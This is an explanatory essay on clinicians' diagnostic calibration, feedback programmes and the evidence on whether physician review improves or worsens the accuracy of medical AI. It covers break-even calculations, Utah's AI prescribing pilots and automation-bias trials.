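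Not every study finds overconfidence. *Bridging the gap between uncertainty, confidence and diagnostic accuracy* (Zwaan and Hautz, 2019) describes a study by Friedman and colleagues in which experienced physicians were more often underconfident than overconfident. Higher confidence can also go with higher accuracy. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of suspicious marks on the face, reports that in the easiest of three settings, participants who felt at least mildly confident were right 78.1% of the time, compared with 71.2% for all participants.

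Evidence from real patients is also more reassuring. *A Novel Tool for Diagnostic Reflection and Calibration* describes a pilot that compared residents' confidence in their diagnoses with whether those diagnoses later changed. Only 6.5% of high-confidence cases had a major change, while 35% of low-confidence cases had no change. The residents' confidence was therefore a useful but imperfect guide to whether a diagnosis would change.

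### Forms of feedback

The most direct feedback is what happened to the patient. *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* describes LOOP, software that uses hospital records to show emergency doctors their patients' outcomes. A dozen emergency physicians tried it in a usability test. *Bridging the feedback gap* proposes a simpler method, a structured message that any member of the later care team can send through the electronic record.

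Clinicians often can't tell from a patient's outcome what went wrong, so some hospitals also have colleagues review the chart. At Geisinger, a health system in rural Pennsylvania, reviewers looked for missed diagnostic opportunities in patient complaints, staff reports and other sources, and confirmed them by reading the record. Trained facilitators then discussed each case with the clinician, holding 28 sessions between January 2019 and June 2020. In a survey, 23 of the 30 clinicians who answered the question said the conversation allowed them to take concrete steps to improve. The programme did not measure whether they made fewer errors afterwards.

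A performance score summarises many cases in one number. Report cards already show surgeons how their patients' death rates compare with their colleagues', but diagnosis is harder to score. According to a talk hosted by MPOG (2023), an American network of anaesthesia departments, a good scoring tool should calculate accuracy across a group of patients, display the result clearly and return it to the diagnostician. Since software will flag some cases wrongly, someone must also be able to check the flagged cases before they count against anyone.

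Doctors can also review themselves. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes a guide for this, which it describes in AHRQ's *Calibrate Dx*. The clinician follows four steps:

1. Choose an area to examine, such as a disease that doctors often miss.
2. Pick three to five of one's own cases, review them, and discuss them with a trusted colleague.
3. Decide what to change, and start changing it.
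4. Look back later to see whether it helped, and choose the next area.

The guide includes the revised Safer Dx instrument, the form researchers use for chart reviews. When paediatric emergency clinicians reviewed their own cases with this form, their judgments agreed moderately with those of diagnostic safety experts. Among those who found an error, 75% had changed how they approached diagnosis, compared with 5.7% of those who found none. This suggests that clinicians mostly change after seeing a mistake, although those who find one may already have been more willing to change.

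### Controlled tests of feedback

Researchers in Rotterdam ran three randomised experiments to test whether telling people the right answer helps them judge their own performance. The results suggest that feedback can help, but that what it improves depends heavily on the cases.

The earliest study has the most encouraging result on calibration. In *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy*, Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2018) had 42 specialists and 43 medical students diagnose three cases. About half of them saw the correct diagnosis after each case. Everyone then diagnosed three new cases without help. On a scale from 0 (confidence matches accuracy perfectly) to 1 (the worst possible match), the feedback group scored 0.18 and the other group 0.26, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Diagnostic accuracy was the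 same in both groups (79% over all six cases).

These were easy cases, so people who had just seen that they were usually right may have become more confident about everything. That would improve calibration on the next easy case without helping anyone spot an error. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) suggest this explanation in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, and their experiment used harder cases. They randomly assigned 69 Dutch general practice residents to diagnose 12 vignettes with or without seeing the correct answer after each.

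Feedback improved neither accuracy (43% with it and 42% without) nor calibration. It did appear to make the residents less sure of their correct diagnoses. Here is their average confidence on a nine-point scale:

| | When right | When wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 6.49 | 5.30 | 1.19 |
| With feedback | 5.90 | 5.11 | 0.79 |

The last column is a rough measure of discrimination, and feedback seems to have reduced it, if anything. Kuhn's team thinks the residents became more cautious in general because they saw their own mistakes. The team decided to analyze right and wrong answers separately only after seeing the main results, so this is a warning sign rather than a firm finding.

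Feedback did make people more accurate in the third experiment. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, had interns diagnose 20 chest X-rays. Some got no feedback, some learned only whether they were right, and some also received the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. The 116 who finished then diagnosed ten new X-rays without help:

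| | Correct | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 49% | 57% | +8 points |
| Right or wrong only | 65% | 64% | −1 point |
| With explanation | 68% | 64% | −4 points |

Confidence and accuracy moved closer together mainly because the interns became better at reading X-rays. The explanations added little. Staal and colleagues measured calibration differently, by how closely each intern's average confidence followed their average accuracy. On this measure, feedback improved calibration for easy X-rays but not for difficult ones, though the test included only two of the latter.

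The design of the cases probably explains why accuracy rose here but not in Kuhn's experiment. The interns chose from the same five answers throughout and saw four examples of each before the test. Kuhn's residents faced 12 different diseases, and learning that one patient has chronic pancreatitis doesn't help much in diagnosing the next patient's tremor. This fits Norman's view that doctors learn about particular diseases, not diagnosis in general. Feedback may therefore most help people who see the same few conditions repeatedly, such as radiologists.

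The wider literature is limited. Prakash and colleagues judged immediate feedback promising for accuracy, but could not calculate an average effect. Learning from other people's mistakes may help less. In *Using clinical cases with diagnostic errors and malpractice claims*, an experiment in general practice training, participants who studied cases involving an error or a malpractice claim later did no better than those who studied neutral versions. Average confidence was about 55% in every group.

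### Obstacles and replies

Clinicians often learn late what happened to their patients. *Feedback for Emergency Ambulance Staff* describes a scheme in which crews heard about their patients one to six months later, and its organiser feared that this was "a waste of time". Automatic messages could shorten the delay within one hospital, but they can't cover patients who went to another. They also miss people who recovered on their own from an illness that nobody identified.

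Small numbers are a harder problem because they would remain even if every outcome were known. If a doctor gets 14 of 20 diagnoses right, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 48% to 85%. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, measuring that accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 cases with known outcomes. Measuring calibration takes more, because each level of confidence needs its own set of cases. The three to five cases in Calibrate Dx are far too few to measure either. A doctor who is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of finding no errors in five randomly chosen cases.

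Calibrate Dx is easier to defend as a way for doctors to learn from chosen cases than as a way to measure them, and it asks doctors to review cases where they expect problems. Meyer and Singh suggest simulated patients as another way to deliver feedback, since the correct diagnosis is known immediately and a doctor could work through dozens of cases in an afternoon. But a doctor's calibration on simulated cases may not match their calibration with real patients.

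Many doctors also dread feedback. They may see criticism of their thinking as a threat to their professional image, and according to AHRQ guidance, fear of malpractice suits discourages frank discussion. Reviewers often disagree about whether an error happened, and Zwaan's experiment showed that they see more bias in the same reasoning when the outcome is bad, so a doctor who calls a review unfair will sometimes be right. AHRQ advises talking about opportunities for improvement instead of errors, and choosing reviewers who know the setting where the case took place. In the Geisinger survey, 25 of 30 clinicians described the conversations as constructive and nonpunitive, which suggests that this approach can work.

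The most serious objection is that feedback could make doctors order too many tests. A doctor who has just learned of a missed blood clot may scan the next fifty patients with chest pain, which would cost money, expose patients to radiation and produce false alarms. Meyer and Singh raised this possibility themselves in 2016 and still listed it as an unknown in 2019. Kuhn's result gives some reason to worry, since the residents who received feedback lost confidence in correct diagnoses.

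Meyer and Singh's main reply is that doctors should get feedback on how they reach a diagnosis as well as on whether it was right. A doctor can act on learning that nobody followed up an abnormal test result or asked about weight loss. Meyer and Singh also want reviews to cover what went right. They suggest that the best diagnostician may be the one who reaches the correct diagnosis with the fewest resources. By that standard, feedback should cover unnecessary scans as well as missed diagnoses.

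Kuhn's team adds that feedback should help doctors recognise the signs that they are likely to be wrong, though researchers don't yet know which signs work best for trainees. Zwaan and Hautz suggest one possible sign is that a patient doesn't respond to treatment as expected. Teaching doctors to watch for such signs seems more likely to improve discrimination than telling them their average score, but none of the Rotterdam experiments tested this.

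Feedback programmes also need funding for the time they take. Relias Media's *Charting a Better Way Forward in Addressing Diagnostic Errors* notes that a programme like Geisinger's takes considerable time and resources, and a field test of Calibrate Dx requires about 20 hours from each clinician over two years. Khan and colleagues point out that clinicians have few incentives to take part, and say that any new task should have strong evidence behind it. A study described in AHRQ's *Evaluation of Calibrate Dx* (2024) may provide some evidence by testing whether the guide improves calibration among hospital doctors at two institutions. The researchers will first develop a way to measure calibration in real clinical practice, and the study runs until January 2029.

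## The view that a clinician's check can make a strong AI less accurate

Every remedy described so far involves rechecking a diagnosis, on the assumption that a second look removes more mistakes than it adds. That assumption is usually safe when the second doctor is about as good as the first, but less safe when a doctor reviews an AI system that is right more often than the doctor is. The doctor will catch some of the AI's errors but also overrule some of its correct answers, and a strong AI produces far more correct answers than errors. A hospital that requires a doctor to approve every AI diagnosis could therefore end up with more wrong diagnoses than one that accepts the AI's diagnoses.

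### GPT-4 with and without a physician

This argument began with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), though that experiment was designed to test whether a chatbot helps physicians diagnose. In late 2023, 50 American physicians, mostly internists, each had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All of them could use their normal resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's GPT-4. The vignettes described real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

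The physicians filled in a grid much like the one in Mamede's guided reflection, with three possible diagnoses and up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the whole grid. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better. The researchers also gave each case to GPT-4 alone three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, and its median score was 92%.

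We can't tell from the trial whether the physicians saw excellent answers and rejected them. They typed their own questions into the chatbot without any training, and nine of the 25 had used it at most once before. Many may never have received the answers that the researchers' prompt produced, and Goh and colleagues suggest the prompt as one explanation for the gap. The scoring also favored GPT-4 because it rewarded a thorough grid, which GPT-4 can fill in within seconds, while a physician with about nine minutes per case will leave things out.

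The 92% figure also comes from only 18 answers to six cases. GPT-4's estimated lead over physicians working without it was 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30. The trial is good evidence that access to a strong AI doesn't give doctors its accuracy, but much weaker evidence that doctors make an AI's answers worse by checking them, because nobody asked them to check an answer.

### Later comparisons

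A much larger study found a similar gap in treatment planning. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, asked 250 physicians to plan treatment for difficult lung cancer cases. Each physician did three cases unaided, three with a search tool and three with an AI system called MedGPT Clinical Explorer. Plans earned up to 100 points for covering requirements that a panel of 20 senior doctors had set for each case. Physicians averaged 53 points unaided, 61 with the search tool and 66 with the AI. The AI's own plans, written in the same format, were shorter but scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians using it.

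That gap is too large and too consistent to be due to chance. But the score measures how completely a plan covers the panel's requirements, and a physician may leave out a step because it seems too obvious to write down. The study did not follow any patients, and several of its authors work for the company that developed the system.

Pooling the medical trials doesn't settle whether a clinician's check makes a strong AI less accurate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched the literature up to June 2025 and found ten published studies that met their criteria. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians working with it did not reliably outperform it. Only two studies could be combined on diagnostic accuracy. Their pooled result suggested that clinicians were 1.59 times as likely to be right with AI as without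 it, but the interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so wide that the estimate is nearly useless. On combined scores for diagnosis and management, again from two studies, clinicians gained about 5 points from AI.

There is far more evidence if we include other fields. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments on many kinds of task. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. The losses were greatest in tasks that involved making decisions. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most involved much weaker AI than clinicians use now. In health care, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, in which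 clinicians working with AI beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

Some readers see the 2026 trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in the European Union, as another case of doctors failing to benefit from good advice. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three rheumatology vignettes. Those using Prof. Valmed averaged 94 seconds per case and were right 33.3% of the time, compared with 206 seconds and 35.0% for those using their usual resources.

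But Prof. Valmed alone was also right only 33.3% of the time, so this was not a case of doctors making a strong AI less accurate. Their approval added nothing to its accuracy. Both groups had answered each case once before looking anything up, and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that their accuracy at that point was 22.2% and 23.3%. The doctors therefore gained about as much accuracy from Prof. Valmed as from an ordinary search, in less than half the time. After using it, they were on average 57% confident in answers that were right a third of the time.

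### When a check helps

Whether a check helps depends on three probabilities:

- e: the AI's answer is wrong.
- c: the reviewer corrects a wrong answer.
- w: the reviewer spoils a right answer by changing it to a wrong one.

After the review, the correct answers are those the AI got right and the reviewer left alone, plus those the AI got wrong and the reviewer corrected:

accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − w) + ec

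Without a reviewer, accuracy is simply 1 − e. The check therefore raises accuracy only if

ec > (1 − e)w

Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and the reviewer corrects 40% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.855 + 0.040 = 89.5%

In 1,000 patients, the AI makes 100 errors and the reviewer corrects 40 of them. But the reviewer also changes 45 of the 900 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. Most people would call this reviewer careful for correcting 40% of the errors and leaving 95% of the right answers alone.

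Dividing both sides of the condition by ew gives c/w > (1 − e)/e. In other words, the reviewer must be more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, by a factor that grows as the AI improves. Here is the same reviewer with three different AI systems:

| AI's error rate | How many times larger c must be than w | Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2 | 67% | 76.9% |
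| 10% | 9 | 90% | 89.5% |
| 2% | 49 | 98% | 93.9% |

The error rate in the first row is close to o1's at triage in the Boston emergency study, and at that rate the reviewer raises accuracy by almost 10 percentage points. The same reviewer makes no net difference when the AI is wrong about 11% of the time, and lowers accuracy when the AI is wrong less often than that. A hospital could introduce review for good reasons, and a software update that improves the AI could then make review harmful, even with the same doctors working just as carefully.

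In practice c and w would not stay fixed. A better AI probably makes subtler errors, which are harder to catch, so c would fall. Doctors who come to trust the AI will also change fewer of its answers, right or wrong. A doctor who approves everything has a c and w of zero and doesn't reduce accuracy, but the hospital is paying for a review that corrects no errors.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious is likely to raise both c, the share of the AI's errors they correct, and w, the share of its right answers they change to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, raising c from 40% to 60% corrects 20 more errors per 1,000 patients. A rise in w of just over 2 percentage points cancels that gain, because reviewers then spoil 20 more right answers.

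None of the trials above measured c and w directly, but a programme in Utah allows a rough estimate. The state lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs, and in the first phase physicians reviewed its decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, when the AI recommended a renewal, the first physician agreed 91% of the time and otherwise asked for more information. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two physicians accepted 97% of the renewals.

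For every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician held up nine, and the second would have approved six of those nine. If the second physician was always right, the first stopped six good renewals and three bad ones, so e is 3% and w is about 6%. At those rates, even a reviewer who caught every bad renewal would lower the share of right decisions from 97% to 94%.

These numbers aren't very reliable, because disagreement between two doctors doesn't show which of them is right, both may have approved some bad renewals, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. A request for more information is also a much less serious failure than a wrong prescription, since the patient may only have to wait.

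### Errors that differ in severity

The break-even condition treats all errors as equally bad, which they are not. Harm can be added to it by multiplying each side by the average harm at stake:

ec × (harm avoided per corrected error) > (1 − e)w × (harm caused per spoiled answer)

With the figures from the main example, this becomes 0.040 × harm avoided > 0.045 × harm caused. The check is worthwhile if the errors it corrects are, on average, more than 12.5% worse than the ones it introduces. That is a small difference, so a check that slightly lowers accuracy can easily benefit patients.

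It can also be bad for them. Suppose that 10 of the AI's 100 errors are grave, such as a missed heart attack, and the other 90 are mild, such as the wrong name for a harmless rash. Count a grave error as 100 units of harm and a mild one as 1. The table shows three reviewers who each correct 40 errors and spoil 45 right answers, so all three have an accuracy of 89.5%:

| | Grave errors left | Mild errors left | Total harm |
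|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 90 | 1,090 |
| Corrects 4 grave and 36 mild errors; adds 45 mild ones | 6 | 99 | 699 |
| Corrects 40 mild errors only; adds 45 mild ones | 10 | 95 | 1,095 |
| Corrects 4 grave and 36 mild errors; adds 5 grave and 40 mild ones | 11 | 94 | 1,194 |

The first reviewer prevents more than a third of the harm, while the last one leaves patients worse off than no review at all, for instance by persuading the team to dismiss a heart attack that the AI had correctly suspected. Average accuracy can't distinguish between these reviewers, so the trials described above don't show whether a doctor's check makes patients safer. Researchers would need to report how many dangerous errors doctors caught and how many they introduced.

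The same reasoning suggests that doctors should review only decisions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as sending home a patient with chest pain. This would use their time better than having them approve everything. But someone has to decide which cases are dangerous, and an AI that has mistaken a heart attack for indigestion will probably classify the case as routine.

### What a clinician knows that the AI does not

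Defenders of review also object that vignettes make the AI's task easier than it would be in a clinic. Goh and colleagues warned against using their results to justify diagnosis without a physician, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the findings in every case. A doctor who examines the patient may find something missing from the text the AI reads, so trials in which both read the same text probably underestimate c.

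The best argument for keeping a clinician involved is that they can add information the AI lacks. A doctor who only reads the AI's answer alongside the record it was based on adds no new information, so the argument applies much more to one who has examined the patient. It also supports having doctors gather the findings more strongly than it supports letting them make the final decision. A hospital could ask a doctor to take the history and examine the patient, then accept the AI's diagnosis unless the doctor can name a finding the AI didn't take into account. No trial described here has tested that rule.

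Clinicians can improve an AI's work in some tasks. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit, 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations. An estimated 85.4% of ratings were 4 or higher when a physician had revised an AI draft, compared with 64.6% for explanations by physicians alone and 53.3% for the AI alone. But it is easier to add value by editing than by overruling, because an editing physician can fix one bad sentence and keep the rest, which is often not possible with a diagnosis.

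The remaining reply is that patients reasonably want a person to be responsible for the decision, and a doctor's signature provides one. But the signature doesn't protect anyone if the doctor can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and it may leave the doctor with the blame for an error that no one could be expected to catch. The company that provides the AI can also be responsible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health, an AI prescribing company, from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that its AI's output causes.

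### Withdrawing review in stages

Nolla's agreement with Utah covers a 12-month pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how physicians gradually step back:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription and must approve it before the patient receives it.
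2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has referred to a doctor.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

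This design suits the break-even condition, because review adds least when the AI is rarely wrong. The question is how much the early stages can reveal about the error rate. Suppose the physicians find no errors at all in the first 100 cases. If the AI's true error rate is p, and cases are independent, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the solution of

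(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3%. An AI that makes one error in 33 prescriptions could therefore pass with a perfect score, and one that makes an error in every 100 would do so more than a third of the time. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases. After 500 cases without an error, the limit is about 0.6%. For its renewal pilot, Doctronic agreed to larger numbers. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were to review 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, for which the limits are 1.2% and 0.3%.

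Even these limits assume that the physicians notice every error. The acne pilot's actual test is looser. The AI can pass with five disagreements in 100, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of only about 89%. High agreement could also mean that the physicians are approving whatever they see. Having two of them work independently helps, but both look at the same scan and questionnaire. The company could test their attention by slipping a few deliberately wrong prescriptions into the queue and counting how many the physicians stop before any reach a patient.

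Rare harms are even harder to detect. If one prescription in 1,000 caused a serious reaction, the chance of seeing none in the first 500 patients would be about 60%. That may be acceptable for acne, which the company chose partly because the risk is low. But 500 patients would be far too few to test a system that decides whether chest pain is a heart attack.

Unlike the first stage, the second lets a physician measure how often the AI is wrong without delaying or blocking correct prescriptions, because the review happens afterwards. This works for acne, where a doctor can usually change the treatment a week later, but it would not work for an emergency patient who needs the correct diagnosis that night.

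In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot. The following month the consumer group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Continuous review is not necessarily safer, as the break-even condition shows, but the criticism is reasonable for the final stage. If the AI issued 100 acne prescriptions in a month and 1% were wrong, a 10% sample would have about a 10% chance of including an error. Even at a 5% error rate, the month's sample would contain no errors about 60% of the time.

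## Do training, warnings and explanations help clinicians reject wrong AI advice?

If a clinician's check makes a strong AI less accurate, a hospital can reduce checking, as Utah's pilots do, or try to make clinicians better at it. Supporters of human review expect training, warnings and explanations to help. Sceptics doubt this because a doctor who doesn't know enough to make a diagnosis may not know enough to judge the AI's. Several research groups have tested whether these measures help by giving clinicians wrong advice and measuring how much it misled them.

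### Planted errors in advice to trained physicians

The main evidence on training comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which Qazi and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes using their normal resources, and could also choose to read recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

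Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the registry entry reproduced by MedPath, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

The scoring, described in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), rewarded reasoning as well as the final answer, as in Goh's GPT-4 trial. Participants given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice containing errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

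The 14-point gap in Qazi's trial may include both the harm from wrong AI advice and the missed benefit of correct advice. The trial can't separate the two, because the comparison group had correct advice and no group worked without AI. Suppose a physician would score 75% on a case without AI, 88% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. The gap between correct and wrong advice would be 28 points, of which 15 would be harm from the wrong advice and 13 would be the missed benefit of correct advice.

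The figure also averages over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was twice as large, about 28 points. For the top diagnosis, the unadjusted figures give

(90.5% + x) ÷ 2 = 76.1%

so x, the accuracy on flawed cases, is about 62%. In other words, physicians still reached the right diagnosis in roughly six of every ten cases where the AI had misled them or tried to. Some of them avoided the error simply by not looking, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

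These numbers allow a rough estimate for the break-even condition, which depends on c, the share of wrong answers a reviewer corrects, and w, the share of right answers a reviewer spoils. Take c as 62% and w as 9.5%, the share of top diagnoses that physicians got wrong despite sound advice. The check then raises accuracy only if the AI's error rate is above

w ÷ (c + w) = 0.095 ÷ 0.715 ≈ 13%

This is only an indication, because physicians who never read the advice distort both inputs. But it suggests that even trained physicians who catch most planted errors would lower the accuracy of an AI that is right 90% of the time.

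Every participant in the trial had been trained, so, as Sánchez points out, it can't show that AI training doesn't work, though many people have taken it as proof of that. The trained physicians lost 14 points overall. If untrained physicians would have lost 28, the training halved the damage, but if they would also have lost 14, it did nothing. The result counts against relying on warnings alone. The physicians had twenty hours of teaching on the limits of language models, a much stronger warning than the line under a chatbot's answer saying that it can make mistakes, and they were still vulnerable to errors they were supposed to be able to spot.

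### Experience as protection

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. In fact, the researchers had chosen its suggestions. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks and what should happen next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

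| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestions were correct, all three groups scored about 80%. The difference in skill between novices and specialists appeared only when the system was wrong. Even the specialists got fewer than half of those mammograms right, though they had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

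As in Qazi's trial, the comparison was with correct advice. A study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, also had its nine readers work without AI. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in only 23% when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern by experience matches Dratsch's. Similarly, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that residents further along in training were much less likely to be misled by wrong estimates.

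These results fit Norman's view that knowledge of the disease is what protects a doctor. They are less useful for designing a course, because 20 hours of training can't provide 15 years of experience reading mammograms. They are also little evidence about a doctor who asks an AI about a disease outside their own specialty, where they are the inexperienced reader.

Teaching doctors how AI fails may also address only part of the problem. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was credited to an AI or to a human expert. If the underlying difficulty is in judging any advice on an uncertain case, a doctor who has learned to distrust chatbots could still be misled by a colleague, and perhaps by a chatbot too.

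Being suspicious of the AI's suggestions also doesn't help clinicians find what the AI missed. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers detected was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Still, readers can't question a suggestion that never appears, so training would have to teach them to search the rest of the image as if the AI weren't there.

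### Explanations of the AI's answer

An explanation should help if it exposes bad reasoning. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in 2023 by giving clinicians an AI whose reasoning was obviously bad. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) notes that the participants came from hospitals in 13 US states. The 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. An AI model gave its own rating for each. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

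The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points with the heatmap. The researchers also trained models to be biased, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points compared with the clinicians' unaided performance.

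The heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from the biased advice. For the model biased by age, the map could highlight low bone density, which is a sign of age and irrelevant to pneumonia. To benefit from the map, a clinician has to work out what the highlighted area means, realise that it is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and reject the AI's answer. Explanations of this type may also add little to the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when a visual explanation was added, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

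Language models can produce written explanations, which doctors might find easier to check than a coloured patch on an X-ray. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's advice. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI advice. The others saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes as they were.

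| Format of the advice | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges arise because Spitzer's team separated cases with sound explanations from those with faulty ones. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

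Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the answer. They did better overall partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and partly because they accepted more of its right answers. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. But that comparison drops the cases where the format mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy still favoured the reasoning. So explanations may well make advice more useful, but this experiment gives little evidence that they make wrong advice easier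 to reject.

The result for lists is more worrying because most assistants offer a ranked differential. Spitzer's team suggests that five named options look complete and discourage radiologists from thinking of a sixth. The same may have happened to Kämmer's students, who became more confident with a checklist that lacked the right answer. However, the formats were wrong about different cases, so the list's wrong answers may have been harder to reject for other reasons. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so asking users which they prefer would not have revealed these results.

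Sánchez offers a plausible reason why explanations do so little to help clinicians reject wrong advice. Checking an AI's argument for a diagnosis in a confusing case takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch, and a doctor who could do that easily would have less need of the advice. By contrast, when an AI marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can check it by looking at the spot.

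### Checking under time pressure

Doctors rarely have as much time for a case as they do in a trial. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown to them. In both rounds, they had to hurry through half of the images.

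The AI improved the experts' performance overall. But in about 7% of consultations, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Earlier studies in other specialties found rates between 6% and 11%. Time pressure made experts rely more on the AI, so these reversals took them further from the correct answer, but it did not make the reversals more common.

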